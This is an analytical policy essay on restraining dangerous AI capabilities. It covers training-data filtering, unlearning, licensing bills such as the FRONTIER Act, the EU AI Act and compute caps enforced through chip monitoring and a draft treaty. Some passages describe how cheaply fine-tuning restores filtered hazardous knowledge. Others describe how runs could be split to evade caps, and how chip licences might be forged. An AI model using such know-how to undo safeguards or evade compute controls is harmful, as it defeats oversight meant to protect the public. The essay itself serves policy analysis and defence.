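The filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP-Bio when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in general knowledge outside biology, common-sense reasoning or reading comprehension, but they warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss. The filtering also removed harmless material. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that one of the filters caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but that only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous.

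The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of text on the forbidden subjects. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such fine-tuning run costs only about $50. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the hard part would be getting suitable text, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That difficulty would be more likely to stop an amateur than a government.

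Filtering also failed to stop models from doing well on questions when they were given a scientific abstract that contained the answer. A model with a search tool can therefore make up for some of what it never learned, although the user could have searched too.

A more precise filter does less damage to neighbouring subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology. In the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering reduced medical skill to the level of an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents reduced it only to the level of one trained with about 1/30. The token-filtered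 model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It became slightly worse at biology but showed no measurable loss in other sciences or the humanities.

Medicine was only a stand-in, but it shows what would be lost if a filter were too broad, since few people want a model that knows no medicine. Rathi and Radford call filtering a "blunt instrument" that is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses. They found that it worked better as their models grew, but frontier models are far larger than any in these experiments, and they suggest that the trend could reverse. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slipped through. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, is a mild precedent, since it picked up basic French from scraps of French in English documents.

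*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether filtering training data can limit a model's ability at offensive hacking without making it worse at defence, and whether a model can still develop dangerous abilities from the text that passes the filter. Hacking ability probably can develop this way, because a model can learn much of the skill from ordinary code.

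Governments could also abuse a legal duty to filter. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, points out that the same techniques can remove historical events or political viewpoints from a model's knowledge. A government that could require companies to delete virology could later require them to delete other subjects. Legislators could reduce this risk by naming the subjects in the statute, so that officials could not add more without a vote.

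### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning, which means training a model on everything and then deleting the dangerous part, has worked badly so far, although it would be cheaper than filtering the data first. Shilov and colleagues used several methods to remove biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia, then measured how much biology text it took to restore that knowledge. It took 13 million tokens after a leading unlearning method, and 85 million when the biology articles had been filtered out before training. A stricter filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, raised this to 92 million.

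Their own method did as well as the stricter filter. During training, it confines what the model learns from biology articles to a reserved set of parameters, which the developer sets to zero afterward. It slowed training on everything else by 6%. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps to remove the forbidden knowledge. In a billion-parameter model, restoring medical knowledge took more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone.

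*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model that holds virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language in separate modules. Switching off a module removes most of what it holds, about as well as filtering the training data does. The developer still has the complete model, so this method would satisfy a law on what companies may sell but not one on what they may create. A thief who took the whole model would also get the modules.

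Some abilities are hard to remove by filtering the training data. In one of their smaller experiments, Roland and colleagues trained a tiny model on children's stories but left out those about deadlines. It still handled such stories as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 65% of its training, presumably because other stories teach most of what a story about a deadline requires. Rathi and Radford's largest model kept far less of its medical skill, since few other texts mention drug doses. The two models differed greatly in size, which affects the figures, but the contrast fits the expectation that filtering works best on knowledge a model can't pick up elsewhere.

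### Systems built for one task

A developer can also avoid unwanted abilities by building a narrow system. A model trained only on protein sequences can't write malware or deceive people. Narrow systems could deliver some of the medical benefits people hope for from AI, but they can't replace a general assistant. They can also be dangerous at the one task they do. Maiwald and colleagues warn that biological models could help someone design new pathogens. Most developers of these models release the parameters openly, and the models are small enough to alter cheaply. Some developers already filter the training data. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect plants, animals and other organisms with complex cells.

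Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with up to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out these proteins made the largest model clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins and left its predictions for other proteins unchanged. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. There was almost none for the family that includes influenza, so a regulator who looked only at the average would have missed a serious gap in the filter's effect. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins cost at most about $80 and restored the lost ability in language-modelling tests. The filter would also handicap vaccine researchers who study viral proteins.

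### Which capabilities a law could sensibly restrict

The best candidates for restriction are abilities that depend on rare knowledge and have few legitimate uses, such as helping someone make a virus spread more easily. Specialists can write questions that test for this ability, the relevant papers are a small part of any training set, and most users would never notice if the ability were missing. The few researchers who need the knowledge could get it in other ways. Filtering those papers out of the training data would make an open-weight model much less useful to an amateur, though it would not stop a well-funded state.

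General reasoning and programming are poor candidates for removal. A model learns them from nearly all its training data, almost every customer uses them, and a developer who removed them would have little left to sell. Deception, another trait that Casar wants to ban, is also hard to remove. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as abusive language, which don't depend on particular facts. Deception is probably more like a tendency.

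Hacking is the hardest case because it is the dangerous ability with the clearest evidence and also one of the most difficult to separate from other abilities. A law could forbid companies to train models specifically to attack computers, but Mythos Preview apparently became good at hacking without such training. To prevent that level of hacking ability, a government would have to limit how good general models become at programming, and defenders would lose the same help as attackers.

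## How would a licence to develop AI work?

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be illegal. Licensing would let the authority decide about AI models one at a time, so Congress would not have to list forbidden abilities in a statute. This could help with an ability like hacking, which developers can't cleanly separate from programming. The authority could let a company with tight security train a strong programming model and refuse to let a careless company train the same one.

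Laws on AI often contain requirements that resemble a licence but are milder. Registration requires a company to tell the authority who it is and what it is doing, but the authority cannot refuse permission. In an audit, an outsider compares the company's conduct with a standard, and the company may carry on after a bad result unless some other rule stops it. Liability lets injured people sue afterwards, which gives a company a reason to be careful, but damages beyond the amount that would bankrupt it add no further deterrent.

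### The steps of a licence

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an influential early case for licensing. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once people have a model, and that copies of models spread easily. It proposed that governments set safety standards, make developers register and report, and enforce the standards. The strongest enforcement measure it discussed was requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model, and possibly another to develop one.

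A licensing law has to identify who must apply. Most proposals use training compute, which a company can estimate before a run begins.

The law also has to say which act needs permission. An American utility needs a permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it starts building a reactor, and further permission before it loads the fuel. A drug company can make a new molecule without asking anyone, but it must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing the drug on people, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. It can't sell the drug until the agency approves it.

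An AI licence could apply to training, to use inside the company or to release. A licence for release alone would not cover internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. But before training, the regulator has no model to examine. A compromise based on drug regulation would let a company file its training plan and start after 30 days unless the regulator objected. The company would then need approval before using the model internally or releasing it.

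A company applying for a training licence could submit results from smaller models, its security plans and a promise to pause training for tests at fixed points. It is harder to decide what standard this evidence should meet. Drug companies run controlled trials and have to show that a drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Reactor designers use the known failure rates of pumps and valves to estimate how often the core would be damaged. AI developers have no comparable failure rates, so nobody could calculate whether a model met a numerical limit on the chance of catastrophe.

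Under a licence, the applicant normally has to prove its case. METR, for example, estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon lay between 5 and 40 hours. If the law forbade anything above 24 hours, the company probably couldn't prove that the model was under the limit, and a regulator probably couldn't prove that it was over. The decision would therefore depend on which of them had to prove its case.

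Finally, the authority must be able to revoke the licence. A nuclear regulator can order a reactor to shut down, and a company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off customers within hours. But if the company has published the model's parameters, revoking the licence doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Because permission to publish is so hard to reverse, the authority has good reason to demand more evidence before granting it.

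### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the most detailed American bill on the subject. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported its introduction in July and traced it to a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides developers by size and adds duties at each level:

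| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report regularly on risks from internal use |
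| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

Under the bill, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current registration statement. This requirement differs from a licence because officials have no power to refuse a properly completed statement. The fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day.

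The bill does license the assessors, which are private bodies called independent verification organisations. To get a licence, an assessor must convince a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security that its methods are sound and that it is independent of the AI industry. It reports to the developer and the government at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will correct any faults, and the assessor has another seven days to say whether the plan is enough. The bill sets no fine for rejecting the assessor's advice, although the Under Secretary's regulations might make some corrections compulsory.

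The assessor must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

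The invented medical model would pass on a simple count of lives. The bill doesn't specify whose benefits count, or whether killing someone is worse than failing to save someone. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but the patients who benefit are usually the ones at risk. Under the bill, a private firm would judge whether benefits to some people justified a danger to everyone else.

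Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but points out two gaps. A company counts as very large only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test, so a research company that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would escape the strictest review. The Under Secretary can also raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, even if developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute. King would let the Under Secretary lower the threshold too, and would add tests of what models can do.

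The bill is likely to change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. A rival outline, the SAFE AI Act, also combines safety frameworks with emergency powers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

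### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the training, internal use or release of a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, and could skip advance notice if the danger left no time for it.

Suppose a company receives a provisional order on 1 March. It has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the company asks on 11 March, the Secretary has to decide by 10 April. The order expires on 15 April, 45 days after it began, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but needs new findings for each renewal.

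The company could bring a constitutional claim before a final order was issued, but it could not challenge the evidence in court until afterwards, so it might lose six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. The federal district court in Washington would then hear any challenge on an expedited schedule and could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

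The power is wider than its name suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a risk can be present today even if the harm would come much later. The Secretary could therefore argue that a model with dangerous knowledge poses such a risk before anyone has tried to misuse it. The definition also leaves out benefits, so the Secretary could suspend the medical model even after an assessor had found it acceptable, if the bill covers the kind of catastrophe feared.

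But the section would also stop every other federal official, including the President, from using any other route to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration has already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills. If the bill became law, a similar order based on imminent catastrophic risk would need written reasons and would be limited in time.

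Anthropic prefers that a judge decide whether to halt a model. Its draft bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington to order a halt. This would protect companies better against an official with a grudge, but every halt would begin with a court case, even if the model was already attacking other people's computers.

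### Testing, shutdown and voluntary review

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would make testing compulsory. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to submit the most powerful systems to the Department of Energy before putting them on the market. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists a fine of at least $1 million a day for non-compliance.

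The bill would make developers take part in the tests but sets no score they must reach. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, the tests are meant to give Congress data for later regulation. The U.S. Senate text requires the department to draw up a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, by MIRI, a research institute that wants superintelligence stopped, notes that the plan is due within 360 days and that even nationalisation is an option. The bill would therefore prepare for a licence. Collecting evidence before choosing a standard is sensible, but developers would still be free to release a model that did badly in the tests.

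Democratic Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act deals with a later stage. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the Act would require covered companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. That could limit the damage from agents running on a company's own computers, but would do little about copies that had already reached other computers.

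Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have enough hacking ability to qualify. An earlier draft proposed voluntary government prescreening, according to The Washington Times (2026).

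The order's section on frontier models states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. This rules out a licence under the order, but Congress could still create one by statute. The Congressional Research Service warns that voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers don't take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, has proposed licensing AI companies through federal charters modelled on those of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would have to approve AI companies worth $1 billion or more, and that a new authority would approve smaller ones. Charters would need reapproval every ten years, and high-risk systems would need separate approval before release. Jayapal has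 not yet introduced a bill, and her framework does not define "AI company".

Some developers now accept more than voluntary review. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he wants companies to assess risks before training or internal use, and wants the government to be able to block models it considers unsafe. He also suggests that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor.

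### The European Commission's powers

The European Union does not license general-purpose AI either, but its AI Act of 2024 is in force. Under the Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

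These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

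A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The law applies mainly to models that companies place on the European market, so it gives the Commission little control over a model that an American company only uses internally. The Commission's strongest influence before release is the threat that the developer could lose European customers afterwards.

### One training run under each text

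The example is an invented American company with $6 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending over the past three years. It plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the FRONTIER Act's threshold and 30 times the European one. The company has trained a frontier model before and wants to sell the new one in Europe as well. In the table, the bills are assumed to have become law as written, with their transition periods over.

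| Text | Before training | Before release | Who could stop it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Register, follow its safety framework and retain an assessor | Publish a report, at the latest on the day of release | The Secretary of Commerce, during training or later, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No permission needed | Submit the model to Energy Department tests | The government could penalise a release without testing, but a bad result would not itself block the model |
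| AI Kill Switch Act | No permission needed | Have a way to shut the system down, if the Act covers the company | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing compulsory | May offer the government up to 30 days' access | Nobody, under this order |
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission once it knows the run will pass 10^25 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | The Commission, in the European market |
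| A full licence | Apply and wait | Apply again and wait | The licensor, by refusing either application or revoking a licence |

Only the full licence would require anyone to say yes.

The FRONTIER Act would give less protection if this were the company's first run above 10^26 operations. The company would become a frontier developer only when training began, and would then have 90 days to register, publish a framework and hire an assessor. With 100,000 chips that each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it could finish the run in about 87 days. The Secretary could issue an emergency order during that time, but might not know the run existed. Congress could close this gap by requiring companies to register when they plan a run.

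The European fine would also be small for this company. If half of its $6 billion in revenue came in the latest year, the maximum fine would be $90 million, less than 1% of its AI spending over the three years. Losing its European customers would probably cost it more than the fine.

### Capture by incumbents

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, received 79 applications from companies wanting to enter the scheduled airline business between 1950 and 1974 and granted none, according to Stephen Breyer's *Regulation and Its Reform* (1982).

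There are also grounds to suspect that leading AI companies support licensing because it would burden smaller competitors. Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, when OpenAI was already ahead, and several contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation* worked for leading developers. Anthropic has drafted its own bill, but according to Baker Botts, the framework behind it would exempt smaller companies. It would apply only to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue is above $500 million or whose yearly research spending is above $1 billion. That exemption makes it unlikely that the bill is meant to burden small competitors. A large developer would have more reason to make halts difficult, which the draft does by requiring them to go through a judge.

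Regulatory capture is a much greater danger under a full licence than under the FRONTIER Act, because no official could use the Act's registration system to keep a competitor out. Even if compliance cost $60 million over three years, that would be only 0.5% of the hypothetical company's AI spending. Jayapal's plan seems more vulnerable, since every large company would have to win a vote in Congress and so would have a strong reason to lobby its members. A licensor can reduce the danger by publishing its reasons, setting deadlines and letting rejected applicants appeal.

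Politicians can also misuse a licensing system. An administration that disliked a company could delay its application or find its safeguards inadequate. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power carries the same risk, although requiring written findings and new reasons every 90 days makes lasting abuse harder.

### Delay

Economists have studied the cost of delay most closely in drug approval. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the number of new drugs then fell by more than half, and concluded that the law cost patients more than it saved them. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that some of the missing drugs would not have worked.

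From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide sooner. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster decisions saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life. On these figures, a well-staffed regulator can reduce delay without losing the benefit of review.

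Deadlines can make a regulator's decisions less safe. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. An AI regulator with 30 days to judge a model might rush in the same way. Letting the regulator extend the deadline once, with published reasons, would be safer than approving the model automatically when time runs out.

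A wrong approval is worse for AI than for drugs. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it, while a dangerous AI model could harm people who never used it. But delay may also do more harm in AI because the technology changes so quickly. A standard FDA review takes about ten months. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it will grow almost sixfold in that time, and the regulator may approve a model that is already out of date. Nuclear licensing is slower still. The operator of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in 2008 for a licence to build two reactors and received it in 2012.

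### Expertise

A licensor also has to understand what it is licensing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, concluded that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework rely on methods that "do not yet exist". These include severe-risk evaluations and outside audits. Hiring more government staff won't solve the problem by itself if nobody knows how to test for a danger.

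The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this by letting private specialists propose their own methods. King argues that such methods can change faster than rules in a statute, and that licensed assessors could recruit engineers from AI companies and experts from safety institutes. But the Under Secretary would still have to judge whether the methods are good enough. Very large developers would not need an assessor until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take clients. A slow licensing process would therefore delay the assessments, and they would never begin if no applicant were good enough.

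Government can build some expertise directly, as Britain has done with its AI Security Institute. King wants Congress to invest heavily in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and notes that the earlier draft of the bill authorised $100 million a year for it. The Department of Energy could add its knowledge of nuclear weapons and other classified subjects. Public pay would still be a problem because AI companies can offer far more, but application fees could help, as they did at the FDA.

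### Assessors paid by the companies they assess

Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would choose and pay its own assessor. King expects competition to reward good work, because no developer wants a slow or incompetent assessor. But developers may also prefer a lenient one. King relies on the threat of losing their licences to deter assessors from being lenient, and the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke an assessor's licence if it loses its independence or misses serious failures.

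*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment that tested this kind of arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid the auditors bonuses for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

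Measuring smoke is much easier than judging an AI company's safeguards, and a second team can check a number more readily than a vague judgement. But auditors in both cases have the same reason to please their client. The FRONTIER Act already includes something like the repeat measurements, since the Under Secretary can order a new assessment to check an earlier one. It bans payments that depend on the result of the annual audit, but leaves the corresponding rules for verification organisations to the Under Secretary. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls the Under Secretary's rulemaking power "narrow".

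The bill also protects assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, few firms might accept the work, because one mistake could ruin them. But the protection also removes a reason for assessors to be careful, when they already depend for money on the companies they assess. Congress could have the government assign an assessor to each company and pay the assessors from a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The companies would still bear the cost.

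## Can AI capabilities be limited by limiting computing power?

The licensing bills mostly use training compute to decide which companies need closer scrutiny. A compute cap would go further by making it illegal to train any model with more than a fixed number of operations. A cap is attractive because regulators can count a model's training compute in advance, which they can't do with its abilities. Software and data are easy to copy and hide, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from very few companies.

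*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how few companies the supply of AI chips depends on. Nvidia designs the vast majority of the chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors in them, and probably only two or three plants can run the production process that most AI chips use. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory that AI chips need. China is building its own supply chain, but governments could still track most new AI chips by monitoring a small number of factories.

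### From operations to chips

A rule of thumb gives the training compute of a language model:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the model. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered biology text had 6.9 billion parameters and processed 550 billion tokens, so training each one took about 6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^11) = 2.3 × 10^22 operations. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in this calculation. Reinforcement learning takes extra operations because the model also has to generate its attempts.

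To enforce a cap, a regulator has to convert a number of operations into a number of chips and the time they run. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in a standard number format. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so about 4 × 10^14 is more realistic. At that rate, one chip performs 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day and would need about 29,000 days to perform 10^24 operations.

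| Training compute | Chip-days | Chips needed to finish in about a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 290 | 10 |
| 10^24 | 29,000 | 1,000 |
| 10^25 | 290,000 | 10,000 |
| 10^26 | 2.9 million | 100,000 |

A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer. A training run of 10^24 operations takes about 290 days on 100 chips, and a regulator who only watched clusters of 1,000 or more would miss it. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A cap of 10^26 operations would therefore be much easier to enforce than one of 10^24.

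### A draft treaty with a cap

Scher and colleagues work at MIRI, the institute that wants superintelligence stopped. Their paper, published in November 2025, contains the full text of a treaty built around these limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Allowed without permission |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing |
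| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training, above 10^23, of a finished model or one that predates the treaty | Banned |

A developer that needed approval would have to show inspectors its training code and data and use only methods on an approved list. An international technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying. Even O'Brien and colleagues' fairly small models would have needed approval. GPT-4 used about 20 times the maximum computing power.

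People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. The limit is a tenth of the threshold for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and because better methods will make future models of the same size more capable.

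The treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but it also presumes that anyone who trains a model in breach of the limits is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore only have to count operations, which avoids much of the trouble that the Sanders–Casar bill has with defining the term.

However, counting operations is a crude way to judge danger. The larger version of Evo 2, the genome model, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the rule of thumb, that took 2.2 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would forbid a similar model even though it couldn't write sentences or malware. The technical body could grant exceptions for medical technology and other work it considered safe, but it would then have to judge a model's likely capabilities, which a compute cap is supposed to make unnecessary.

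**Registering the chips.** Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them if necessary and submit a register. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, and serial numbers where available. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, and most large data centres could stay where they were.

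Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly because the banned runs would take so long on them. With a faster, less precise number format and good equipment, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days but need two years to reach 10^24.

Monitors would track each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Member countries could normally sell chips to one another but not to countries outside the treaty, which would give outsiders a reason to join.

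To check what the chips are doing, inspectors could work in the data centres permanently, install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the declared computations to see whether the results match. They could also require slow cables between chips. With 2025 methods, training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does, so slow cables would make training impractical but still let a company serve its customers. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

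**Surprise inspections.** A country could request an inspection of a suspicious site in another country, which would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the treaty's Executive Council approving the request. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could act only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Inspections are harder to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, because they go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop them.

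The two governments would still have satellites, spies and whistleblowers, to whom the treaty offers asylum. Refusing an inspection would also look suspicious. But a government that could not confirm its suspicion would have to ignore it or act without proof.

The treaty would let members respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware, even in countries that never joined. Before leaving, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and that the political will for their own treaty does not exist. A later section discusses how governments might negotiate one.

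They accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor computers and researchers, but they argue that without a treaty, between one and ten people at a private company might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a worse concentration of power. This argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon. If it is a century away, the monitoring would create a risk of abuse now and bring little benefit for decades.

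### Limits built into the chips

Inspectors would have less to do if the chips enforced the cap themselves. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button", a combination of laws, records of who owns which chips, and technical limits. They describe several such limits:

- **A counter in the hardware.** A second processor, sealed in a tamper-proof box with the AI chip, would add up the operations behind a model and halt the run at the cap. It would pass a "receipt" with each intermediate result so that the next chip could continue the count. This needs several more years of research.
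- **Offline licensing.** A chip would receive a budget of operations and stop or slow down when it had used them up, until a regulator issued a new licence. Manufacturers could add this to existing chips through a software update within about a year, but a skilled attacker might forge a licence or disable the counter.
- **Fixed sets.** Slow connections would prevent owners from joining many chips into one large cluster.
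- **Model locking.** The chips would encrypt a new model so that it could run elsewhere only with a regulator's key. The company that trained it could still misuse it internally.

Suppose every chip gets a licence for 10^21 operations, which lasts about 29 days of continuous training. If the cap is 10^24 operations, 1,000 chips working together can reach it before any of them needs a new licence. To enforce the cap, the regulator would also have to know which chips were working on the same model. Al Ramiah and colleagues recognise that a developer could split a large run into pieces that each looked legal.

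*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes three abilities a government might need: restricting training, restricting inference (running a finished model) and restricting post-training (training a finished model further). A cap on new training runs is enough only if no existing model is too dangerous to run or to improve.

They also grade dozens of possible measures by how ready the technology is. Governments could track chip shipments, inspect data centres, set compute thresholds and protect whistleblowers without any new technology. They give low grades to location trackers inside chips and to chips that monitor their own use, because neither has a working prototype. Al Ramiah and colleagues' estimate of one year for offline licensing is consistent with these low grades, because it is for a quick software version that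 they rate as easy to tamper with. For now, a government that needed to be certain would have to send inspectors.

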